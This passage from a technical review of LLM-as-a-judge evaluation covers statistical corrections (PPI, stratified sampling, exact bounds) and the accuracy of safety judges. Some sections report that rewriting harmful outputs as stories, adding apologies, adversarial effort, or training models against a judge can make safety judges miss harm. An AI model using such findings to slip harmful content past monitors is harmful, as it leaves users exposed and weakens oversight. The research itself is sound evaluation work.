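With a reference answer, the judge can compare answers instead of solving the question itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, using 1,200 human-labelled model answers and a new set of finance questions. According to a commercial summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. References written by people greatly improved the judges' agreement with the human labels and reduced self-preference.

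Giving a judge the correct answer can help a great deal if the answer is short. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded models' answers to mathematics exam questions with the correct answer in its prompt. Fixed rules could extract a final answer from 70,431 of the 95,072 outputs with whole-number solutions, and GPT-5's verdict matched that of the rules on 99.3% of those 70,431. The outputs from which the rules couldn't extract an answer may also be harder for a judge.

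References help less when several answers are acceptable. In *AgentJudgeBench*, they improved QwQ-32B but lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because these judges gave worse scores for the order of the calls. Verma and colleagues argue that the judges penalised valid sequences for differing from the reference. They also tested Gemini with the reference for an unrelated task. Its alignment on hard outputs from Llama 3.3 70B was 78.9% with either reference and 84.6% with none. If Gemini had simply copied the reference, the unrelated one should have led to far worse alignment than the right one, so any reference may just have made it harsher. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the paper's main results give 82.2% for the right reference, not 78.9%.

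References cost less than human labels. An expert who writes references for 500 questions can reuse them for every later model, while correcting the judge's scores requires new labels for each model. But if a reference is wrong, the judge will fail every model that answers the question correctly, which hurts strong models most.

### How much of a true gap survives

Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard. The judge grades 95% of answers correctly on the easy half and 60% on the hard half, and within each half it is equally likely to misgrade correct and incorrect answers. Models E and F both answer 90% of the easy questions correctly. On the hard questions, E is right 70% of the time and F 50%, so their true scores are 80% and 70%.

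On the easy half, the judge passes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of each model's answers. On the hard half, it passes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of E's answers and 50% of F's. The overall judge scores are therefore 70% for E and 68% for F, a difference of two points when the true difference is ten. With 1,000 questions per model, the standard error of the measured difference is also about two points.

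Shared calibration recovers less than half of the gap. Across both halves, Youden's J is 0.484 on E's answers and 0.483 on F's, so a check that J is the same for both models would pass. But sensitivity and specificity differ between the models, because hard questions account for a larger share of F's bad answers than of E's, and a smaller share of its good ones. Using E's error rates for both models gives estimates of 80% for E and 76% for F. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows error rates to differ between strata, as do Lee and colleagues. In this example, separate rates for easy and hard questions would remove the bias.

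PPI with a random labelled sample from each model also restores the ten-point gap on average. But the models differ on the hard half, where using the judge saves few labels (τ is only about 1.04, compared with 2.5 on the easy half). An evaluator who stratifies by difficulty should therefore put about 70% of the labels on hard questions.

In practice, people may do the opposite. Hard answers take longer to grade, and annotators may skip them or mark them "unsure", in which case they drop out of the data. The table shows what PPI with λ = 1 would then estimate, if the skipped hard answers are typical of the hard half:

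| Share of hard questions in the labelled sample | Model E | Model F | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no skipping) | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 points |
| 20% (annotators skip three-quarters of the hard answers) | 76.4% | 71.2% | 5.2 points |
| 0% (annotators skip all the hard answers) | 74.0% | 72.0% | 2.0 points |

An evaluator who knows which questions are hard can correct the error in the second row by weighting the labels so that each half counts equally, unless annotators skip the hardest answers in the hard half. Correcting the error in the last row requires new labels.

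The evaluator also has to define "hard" by what the judge finds difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found only a weak correlation between how hard summaries were for human raters and how hard they were for AI judges. Judges had relatively more trouble with consistency, while people had more with coherence. Questions that annotators find hard may therefore be a poor guide to where the judge errs, although they show where labels are likely to be missing.

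### When the human labels are unreliable too

Annotators who don't skip the hard answers may grade them wrongly. Tan and colleagues used answer keys in JudgeBench for this reason. They argue that crowd workers under time pressure can't reliably check difficult mathematics or code, and may prefer an answer that is longer or seems more plausible.

PPI treats these mistakes in the human labels as the truth. Suppose that the human labels in the example are right on all the easy answers but on only 85% of the hard ones, with errors equally likely in both directions. People then pass 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 64% of E's hard answers and 50% of F's. Even with unlimited labels, PPI will give 77% for E and 70% for F, a gap of seven points instead of the true ten.

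Agreement between annotators gives some indication of how reliable their labels are, but the usual percentage can be misleading because it includes agreement by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that people agreed on 82.7% of MT-Bench comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.478, well below the 0.8 that the paper cites as the accepted threshold. Annotators can also agree on a wrong answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges fine-tuned on human labels inherit the labellers' biases and inconsistencies. Such a judge may agree closely with new labels from similar people because it makes the same mistakes.

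Unreliable labels can also make judges look more alike than they are. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the models' residuals. The same human rating enters every model's residual, so an error in it pushes all the residuals in the same direction, even if the models' own errors are unrelated.

Some disagreements arise because scorers apply different standards to the same facts. Verma and colleagues compared their scoring program with a human annotator on 120 hard tasks. The two agreed on 92.7% of the scores overall but on only 82.5% of those for inputs. The program penalised extra inputs that the software would accept, but the annotator did not penalise them. An evaluator can settle such cases by writing down a rule before labelling starts.

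If experts still disagree after that, the evaluator can calculate the PPI estimate twice, first counting every disputed answer as good and then as bad. With λ fixed and 10% of the labelled sample in dispute, the two estimates will be exactly ten points apart. That range does not shrink as the sample grows, and it is as wide as the difference between models E and F.

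## Experiments on judges of harmful content

Harmful replies are rare and hard to judge, and people often disagree about them. If 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 99% of the time. As in the earlier example of replies to dangerous requests, a small labelled sample may contain almost none of the harmful replies that the judge missed.

The two kinds of error also differ in severity, since a false alarm penalises a harmless reply, while a miss can let dangerous instructions reach a user. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are harmful. Judge G flags 60% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the rest, so it makes 400 misses and 990 false alarms, which together are as bad as 40,990 false alarms. Judge H flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the rest, so it makes 100 misses and 4,950 false alarms,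 which together are as bad as 14,950 false alarms. H is a much better safeguard, but it gives a worse estimate of the share of harmful outputs, at 5.85% compared with 1.59% for G and a true value of 1%.

A single harm rate also hides differences in severity. If ten of the 100,000 outputs give usable help with a weapon, a judge that misses all ten lowers the measured rate by only 0.01 percentage points. A random sample of 500 outputs has a 95% chance of containing none of them.

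### Changes in style and wording

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether the style of a reply affects a judge's miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that it passes. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs with human labels and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels gave the same verdict in at least 99% of cases. Four open-weight safety judges graded both versions. Bullet points made little difference, but stories changed the error rates considerably:

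| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each output counts for two percentage points here, so the smaller changes could be noise. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful outputs when they were written as stories. It flagged 55% of the original outputs and 39% of the stories, although half were harmful in both versions. A model that answers in stories would therefore be rated safer than one that gives the same information plainly. Shared calibration would increase the error, because the judge overstates harm by five points on the original outputs, and subtracting those five points from the stories' score lowers it to 34%, when the true rate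 is 50%.

People who set out to deceive safety judges can also do so, and Eiras and colleagues got some judges to miss every harmful output.

Models often apologise when they refuse a request, so a judge may learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested the effect of an apology by showing 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the apologetic answer, measured as wins minus losses, was 97%, and GPT-4o's was 83%. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while the smaller Command R preferred the answer without the apology.

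The effect was smaller in comparisons between two different models. Adding the apology to one model's answers raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 6 with Llama 3 70B. These increases are still enough to reverse many comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers had an even larger effect on some judges, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

A check against human labels would not necessarily have revealed these problems. The judges agreed with the majority of three annotators in 62–71% of the 2,303 pairs, and those with the highest agreement were not reliably the least sensitive to wording. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was more robust than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected its judgments.

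### Whether judges miss harm or exaggerate it

Several papers report that their judge produced more missed harmful outputs than false alarms, but these counts depend heavily on which outputs people labelled. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two experts label 270 responses. The judge missed 26 harmful responses and raised 10 false alarms. The paper reports these as a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both figures are shares of all 270 responses. The paper's precision figure implies that about 195 of the responses were harmful, so the judge was wrong on about 13% of the harmful responses and about 13% of the harmless ones. Misses outnumbered false alarms only because the sample contained more harmful responses.

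A judge's misses can matter more than they appear to. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a check of GPT-4o-mini in which people labelled 100 responses it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. They disagreed with one of the "unsafe" verdicts and 13 of the "safe" ones. The paper concludes that its reported harm rates are mild underestimates. But if these error rates hold for all responses, the size of the underestimate depends on how many responses the judge passes. When the judge flags half of the responses, the true harm rate is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 13% = 56%. When it flags only 5%, the true rate is about 17%, more than three times the judge's figure. The judge would therefore underestimate harm most for the safest models.

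Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. On human rights questions, *UDHRBench* (2026) found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed more violations than they wrongly reported, while another judge made more false alarms than misses. With one prompt, Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 20 to one, but adding sample gradings to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. One judge's safety filter often blocked it from grading the violating answers, so an evaluator who drops these ungraded answers from the data removes mostly harmful outputs.

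*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge configurations on conversations between people and AI companions. The judges flagged between 3% and 90% of harmless conversations as harmful. The share was 26% for GPT-5.4, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If 1% of conversations were harmful, a judge that flagged 26% of the harmless ones would flag at least 25 harmless conversations for each harmful one it caught. However, ordinary conversations may be easier to grade than those in the benchmark.

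The errors can also depend on which model wrote the output, as in the earlier experiments on self-preference. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared an AI judge's labels with human labels on 100 outputs from each of nine models. The labels differed on 12% of outputs overall but on 36% of those from OPT, an older model, mostly because the judge labeled outputs as hate speech when people did not.

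### Misses that judges share

A judge can be confident even when it misses harmful content. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability. The setup accepts Jev's verdict when its confidence is at least 93% and can send other outputs to a stronger judge. On a public dataset with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11%, and made no confident false alarms. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then needed the second judge.

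Other judges missed many of the same responses. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses, when about three would be expected if the two judges' errors were unrelated, and WildGuard missed 16. Stronger judges did no better in a later test, which used outputs from models trained to score well with Jev. Jev confidently passed ten outputs that human annotators labelled harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them.

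Those ten outputs may be borderline cases, though. The two annotators' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.21, and they had not both called any of the ten outputs harmful before they settled on a final label. Using another AI judge as the standard gave an even less reliable count. When Qwen3Guard flagged an output that Jev had confidently passed, the final human label was "harmful" only 13% of the time.

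*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results for judges, based on 6,642 human labels of outputs from four open-weight models that various attacks had pushed towards harmful replies. People labelled only outputs that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged, and they found just 22% of these harmful. Four other judges then graded a balanced set of 2,746 of the outputs and were right not much more than half the time. On replies to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

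These figures show that false alarms can be common across judges. On some kinds of request, the four judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with people. The figures don't measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs, because every harmless output in the set had already misled one judge. They also don't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because people labelled none of the outputs it had passed.

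### Subtle and unfamiliar harms

The harms that judges miss appear to be mostly subtle ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* describes all 26 of its judge's misses as subtle, and *AICompanionBench* found that judges struggled with implicit harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were less consistent on harmful financial advice than on explicit violence. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that ShieldGemma flagged few responses about cyberattacks and financial crime but more about chemical and radiological weapons. Neither of the last two papers had human labels, so they can't show which judge was right when judges disagreed. There is less evidence on whether judges miss the most severe harms more often than milder ones.

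Judges can also miss harm when a prompt contains unfamiliar terms. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges 194 user prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, near the end of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. But the judges mostly failed to follow instructions that changed the definition of what was unsafe. Writing an unusual safety policy into the judge's prompt may therefore have little effect, so an evaluator with such a policy needs people to label outputs under it.

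### Estimating a harm rate of 1%

For judge G, the 100,000 outputs divide as follows:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 600 | 990 |
| Judge passes | 400 | 98,010 |

The raw flag rate is 1.59%, so the judge overstates the harm rate by 0.59 percentage points, even though it passes 40% of the harmful outputs. It agrees with people on 98.6% of outputs, slightly less than a judge that passes everything would.

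Suppose the evaluator can afford 500 human labels. A random sample of 500 outputs contains on average five harmful ones, two of which the judge missed. There is a 13% chance (0.996⁵⁰⁰) that the sample contains none of the harmful outputs the judge missed. In that case PPI corrects for the judge's false alarms but not for its misses, and the original version of PPI gives an estimate of about 0.6% on average.

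The table shows the standard error of the estimate for five ways of using the labels. The methods in the last two rows use the judge's verdicts only to decide which outputs people label.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels alone | 0.44 |
| Random sample, original PPI (λ = 1) | 0.53 |
| Random sample, PPI with the best λ (0.37) | 0.39 |
| 250 flagged and 250 passed outputs | 0.40 |
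| 55 flagged and 445 passed outputs | 0.31 |

The original PPI does worse than the human labels alone because the judge makes 1,390 errors while only 1,000 outputs are harmful. Tuning λ solves this problem, but the gain is modest. 500 labels with the judge are about as useful as 640 without it.

The last two rows are cases of stratified sampling, with the flagged and passed outputs as strata. The estimate is unbiased for any split of the labels between the strata, even if the judge's scores are inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about groups based on a model's confidence.

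Splitting 500 labels equally between flagged and passed outputs gives a less precise overall estimate than using 445 of them on passed outputs. Passed outputs are 98.4% of the total. With 250 labels in that group, each harmful output that people find adds 0.39 points to the estimate, and finding one more or one fewer is largely a matter of luck. With 445 labels, each one adds only 0.22 points. An equal split does include far more flagged outputs than the eight or so in a random sample of 500, but flagged outputs are only 1.6% of the total, so even a large error in their harmful share has little effect on the overall estimate.

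The best split therefore puts 89% of the labels on outputs that the judge passed, and gives the same precision as 1,000 random labels without a judge. The evaluator can't know the exact best split in advance, but labeling 100 flagged and 400 passed outputs would be almost as precise, with a standard error of 0.32 points. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size, one of the options in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, gives a standard error of 0.39 points, the same as tuned PPI.

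The choice of method can also change which judge is more useful. With tuned PPI, judge H gives a standard error of 0.42 points, slightly worse than G's 0.39. With the best split for each judge, H gives a lower standard error than G, 0.23 points against 0.31, because H passes far fewer harmful outputs.

Some evaluators label only the flagged outputs because they find more harm there. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusts attack success rates this way, multiplying the flag rate by the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. In this example, that gives 1.59% × 37.7% = 0.6%. This removes the false alarms, but labeling more flagged outputs will never reveal the 400 harmful outputs that the judge did not flag.

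If the judge gives a graded score, the evaluator can sample high-scoring outputs for labeling more often and weight the labels to correct for this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this approach for online content and also weights items by how often people see them. As with active inference, the method works poorly for harmful outputs that the judge confidently passes.

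### Intervals when there are few harmful outputs

A standard 95% interval requires estimates from repeated samples to follow a roughly bell-shaped curve. It also requires an accurate standard error, which the evaluator has to estimate from the same sample. With only five expected events, neither condition holds well. A sample that happens to contain few harmful outputs produces both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is narrow when the estimate is too low.

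For example, suppose the true rate of harmful outputs is 1%, and people find two harmful outputs among 500 random ones. The interval without a judge is 0.4% ± 0.55 points, or −0.15% to 0.95%, which includes impossible negative values but excludes the true rate. People will find two or fewer harmful outputs in 12% of samples of this size. Overall, the interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low.

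The split with the smallest standard error has the same weakness. There is a 16% chance that none of the 445 passed outputs in the sample is harmful, in which case the formula treats the judge's misses as zero, with no uncertainty. If people also find 21 harmful outputs among the 55 flagged, the interval runs from 0.4% to 0.8% and again excludes the true rate.

The Clopper-Pearson method avoids this by calculating the probability of each possible count directly. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest harm rate at which the chance of finding so few harmful outputs is still at least 5%. If people find none among m random outputs, the bound, q, is the solution of:

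(1 − q)ᵐ = 0.05

If none of m sampled outputs is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 3/m, or 0.67% for 445 outputs. If k of them are harmful, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that such bounds work at any sample size. If the true rate lies above the bound, then by definition a count as low as the observed one had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Counts that low occur in fewer than 5% of samples, so the bound is too low in fewer than 5% of evaluations.

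The evaluator can apply the method to each group separately. Of 55 flagged outputs, 21 were harmful, which gives a 97.5% upper bound of 52% on the harmful share of flagged outputs. None of 445 passed outputs were harmful, which gives a bound of 0.83% for that group. Weighting these bounds by the groups' shares of all outputs gives an upper bound of about 1.6% overall. Each group's bound fails at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined bound holds at least 95% of the time.

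One-sided bounds suit safety decisions because the evaluator often wants to know only whether the harm rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) frames certification as a test of whether a model's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a threshold. A lower bound would often add nothing, since it is zero when people find no harmful outputs, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

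The same method can bound a judge's miss rate, as in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026). The sample then contains only harmful examples, and the method counts those the judge misses. Jev's 30 confident misses among 267 harmful responses give a 95% upper bound of about 15%. A random sample of 500 outputs might contain only five harmful ones. If the judge missed two of them, the bound would be 81%. A tighter bound therefore requires more harmful outputs. These must resemble the harmful outputs of the model being evaluated, or the bound may not apply to that model.

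Exact bounds need many labels when the limit is low. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of passed outputs are harmful, people would have to label about 3,000 of them and find none harmful. Exact bounds also require simple counts, so the evaluator can apply them to flagged and passed outputs separately but not directly to a PPI estimate, which combines several averages. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) offers another way to build intervals from predictions and labels, including intervals that stay valid while the evaluator keeps adding labels.

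None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the human labels, which matter more when harm is rare. If the true harm rate is 1% and annotators wrongly mark one in 200 harmless outputs as harmful, those mistakes add about half a percentage point to the measured rate.

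## Tests of the correction methods on simulated and real data

To test a correction method, researchers need to know the true score it should recover. They can simulate the outputs and the judge's errors, or take a dataset with a human label for every output, hide most of the labels and see how close the method comes to the true score. If they repeat the test many times, they can also measure coverage, which is the share of evaluations in which the method's interval contains the true score.

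### Simulating a judge that grades one model better

Fiedler simulated a comparison between two models whose true scores differed by five points. For each model, the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity, but both were higher for the stronger model. Fiedler measures this gap with ΔJ, the difference between the judge's Youden's J on the two models. One set of simulations kept ΔJ at 0.05 and varied J. The other kept J at 0.3 for the weaker model and raised ΔJ from zero.

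Shared calibration had low coverage even when J was moderate and ΔJ was only 0.05. When ΔJ reached 0.3, its bias was larger and its coverage lower than those of the raw judge scores. To see why, suppose two models have true scores of 70% and 75%, and people have labelled only the weaker model's answers. If J is 0.3 for both models, the judge passes 56% and 57.5% of their answers, and dividing the 1.5-point gap by 0.3 recovers the true gap of five points. If J is 0.6 for the stronger model, the judge passes 65% of its answers. The raw gap is then nine points, four more than the true gap, and dividing it by 0.3 gives 30 points.

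PPI with separate labels for each model had close to 95% coverage throughout. Rogan-Gladen with separate labels avoided most of the bias but was much less precise.

These simulations test shared calibration under fairly favorable conditions, and it can perform worse with real judges. In the simulations, the stronger model is never the harder one to judge, so a mismatch tends to exaggerate its lead rather than reverse it.

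### Four subjects from MMLU-Pro

Fiedler also tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then read their reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human labels.

For each subject, Fiedler chose a random third of the questions as the labelled sample and used the rest to test the estimates. Shared calibration used labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one with no labels yet. PPI used the same total number of labels, divided equally between the models. In biology, shared calibration used 239 labels for Qwen, and PPI used about 120 per model.

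The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared calibration | PPI, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
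| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

Shared calibration gave estimates further from the truth than the raw scores in all eight comparisons, and its 95% intervals missed the true lead in six.

In biology, the worst case, both judges underrated Gemma and overrated Qwen, so the raw scores put Qwen well ahead even though it was the weaker model. Shared calibration then widened this wrong gap by dividing it by J for Qwen, which was 0.38 with Mistral Large and 0.53 with Gemma 4 31B. The raw and shared-calibration intervals all excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident that Qwen was better. The usual worry that judges favor their own model family doesn't explain this, because Gemma 4 31B underrated Gemma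 by ten points.

The biology results at least included warning signs, since J for Gemma was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, and the intervals for ΔJ were far from zero.

There was no such warning in mathematics. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero with both judges. Shared calibration still showed a significant lead for Qwen, although the models were practically tied. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, J differed by only 0.03 between the models, but shared calibration underestimated Gemma's score by five points.

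The law results show how a large bias can go unnoticed. Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, while the true scores were 33% and 31%. Both raw scores were 39 points too high, and these errors happened to cancel when the scores were compared, so Gemma's measured lead over Qwen was almost exactly right.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may arise because the judges graded the reasoning, while the answer key covers only the final letter. A judge that correctly rejected faulty reasoning would count as wrong if the model still reached the right letter. PPI can correct for this mismatch as it can for any other, but the measured values of J may understate how well these judges assess reasoning.

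### Why PPI overshot in biology

In biology, PPI identified the right winner but estimated its lead at nearly three times the true size. Three of the four PPI intervals Fiedler reports for biology were entirely above the true value. This doesn't contradict the proof that PPI is unbiased, because the proof concerns the average over many random labelled samples, and Fiedler drew only one for each subject.

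The published error rates match a labelled third of the questions in which Gemma answered 193 of 239 correctly and Qwen answered 163. Most of the overshoot was already in these human labels. On their own, they would have given scores of 80.8% and 68.2%, a lead of 12.6 points, compared with a lead of 4.8 points on the other two-thirds of the questions.

The judge scores then made it slightly worse. With all 239 labels per model and Mistral Large as judge, λ comes to about 0.05 for Gemma, so the correction hardly changes Gemma's score. For Qwen, λ is about 0.48. Mistral Large passed 86.6% of Qwen's labelled answers and 82.6% of the others, which gives:

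PPI estimate for Qwen = 68.2 + 0.48 × (82.6 − 86.6) = 66.3%

Qwen's true score on the other questions was 71.8%, so the correction moved its estimate in the wrong direction. Gemma's estimated lead became about 14.3 points, close to the published 14.2.

By a rough calculation, a random split would produce a discrepancy this large between the labelled and unlabelled questions a few times in a hundred. The paper covers four subjects, so one such split isn't very surprising.

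Fiedler's explanation is instead that PPI's intervals can miss the true value when judge quality is very low. But when each model has its own labels, a low J only makes PPI rely more on those labels, which doesn't bias the estimate. In law, J with Mistral Large was only 0.14 for Gemma and 0.18 for Qwen, yet PPI's estimate was within two points of the true lead. The low J matters in biology because a good judge would have shown that the labelled third was unusually favourable to Gemma, and the correction would have removed much of the error.

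Doubling the labels didn't help, because the smaller labelled samples were random halves of the same third. With Mistral Large, the estimate only moved from +14.9 to +14.2, while the interval shrank from 18 points wide to about 10.

### Comparing the estimators

Chen and colleagues compared PPI and Rogan-Gladen with two other estimators. One is based on the efficient influence function. For pass/fail grades, it amounts to measuring the human pass rate separately among the answers the judge passed and those it failed, then weighting each rate by that group's share of all answers. In the first worked example, people passed 114 of the 140 labelled answers that the judge passed and 6 of the 60 that it failed. The judge passed 70% of all the answers, so the estimate is 0.7 × 114/140 + 0.3 × 6/60 = 60%. The other estimator, maximum likelihood, chooses the values of the true score, sensitivity and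 specificity that make the observed labels and judge scores most probable.

With a large labelled sample, both are as precise as PPI with the best λ. The original PPI comes next, and Rogan-Gladen is last.

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the methods ranked in much the same order with 20, 100 and 200 human labels out of 2,000 outputs. The true score ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. All the corrected estimators had coverage near the intended 90%, except that Rogan-Gladen's was too high with few labels. Tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of the original PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's.

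These simulations did not include an estimate from the human labels alone, which makes the judge look more useful than it was. With a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels (ρ²) is at most 0.04, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 4%. In this case, the original PPI is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Much of the advantage of tuned PPI must come from giving the judge's labels little weight.

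The same paper tested the estimators on real human preferences, drawing a random 10% as the labelled sample and repeating the draw 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true win rate. Tuned PPI's intervals contained it close to 90% of the time in all six. Rogan-Gladen's intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide.

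### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* restricts the judge's sensitivity and specificity to a certain range in the maximum likelihood method. Without this restriction, a fit to few labels may produce implausible error rates.

The ranges come from the labelled sample. The method starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, updates on the labels, and keeps the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. The ranges narrow as the evaluator collects more labels. If the judge catches 5 of 8 bad answers, the method limits its specificity to between about 42% and 77%. If it catches 54 of 80, as in the first worked example, the range is 61% to 73%.

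This accepts some bias in return for lower variance. A 75% range leaves out the judge's true error rate about a quarter of the time, and the estimate may then have an error that more judged outputs can't fix. The paper reports a mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) up to about 9% lower than that of other methods without stratification, which is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The largest gains came with the smallest labelled samples.

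The bias may also differ between models and distort the gap between them. The paper mentions that limits could come from outside sources. If an evaluator took these limits from another model's outputs, self-preference or a difference in difficulty could make them wrong, as with shared calibration.

### Very small labelled samples

With very few human labels, PPI can give worse estimates than the labels alone, and Arawjo cites Eyre and Madras for this. He also cites Mani and colleagues for evidence that this can happen even with tuned PPI, and puts the risk at around 15 to 50 labels. The proof that tuning never hurts holds only for large samples, because the evaluator has to estimate the tuning weight λ from the same labels.

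A standard regression result is that estimating λ from n labels multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3) if judge scores and human labels are normally distributed and the number of judged outputs is very large. Under these assumptions, the judge helps only if ρ² is greater than 1/(n − 2). That threshold is about 0.04 with 30 labels, 0.08 with 15 and 0.33 with 5. Many of the judges described earlier would not reach 0.33. Intervals that treat the estimated λ as exact will be too narrow.

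Arawjo's software package, evalstats, makes two changes to deal with this. It first estimates λ many times from random resamples of the labelled outputs, and records the share of resamples in which λ is at least 0.5. The final weight is:

λ used = w × estimated λ + (1 − w) × that share, where w = n/(n + 20)

With 20 labels, w is 0.5. If the estimated λ is 0.6 and 90% of the resamples give at least 0.5, the weight becomes 0.75. With 200 labels, w is 0.91, so the weight depends mostly on the λ estimated from the labels. The package also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in λ. The adjustment can reduce statistical power by a few percentage points when the judge is very good.

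Arawjo ran about 3.7 million simulated experiments in which the groups being compared had the same true average. The simulated judges could be biased, for example by favouring one group, and some also made random errors. Tests on raw judge scores often found differences that did not exist. The nine corrected tests kept the rate of false findings near the intended 5% when the human-labelled outputs were a random sample. When the sample was not random, the corrected tests did worse, although those that compared the same items under each condition performed best.

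A judge may add little to the human labels even when the rate of false findings is low. In the simulations, using a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 was equivalent, on average, to having about 1.6 times as many human labels. At a ρ² of 0.2, the benefit could be as little as 6%. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and 30 labels per condition, and the package gives no corrected results with fewer than 15.

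### A false finding about student essays

Arawjo also tested the correction on 860 real essays by students learning English. Two trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly across the four essay topics (p = 0.47). Six AI judges then graded the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. In a labelled sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' agreement with the raters was 0.66 on a chance-corrected scale, a level conventionally called "substantial".

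The raw judge scores nevertheless showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. These errors were small, but they differed between the topics being compared, and with 860 essays they were enough to produce a false finding.

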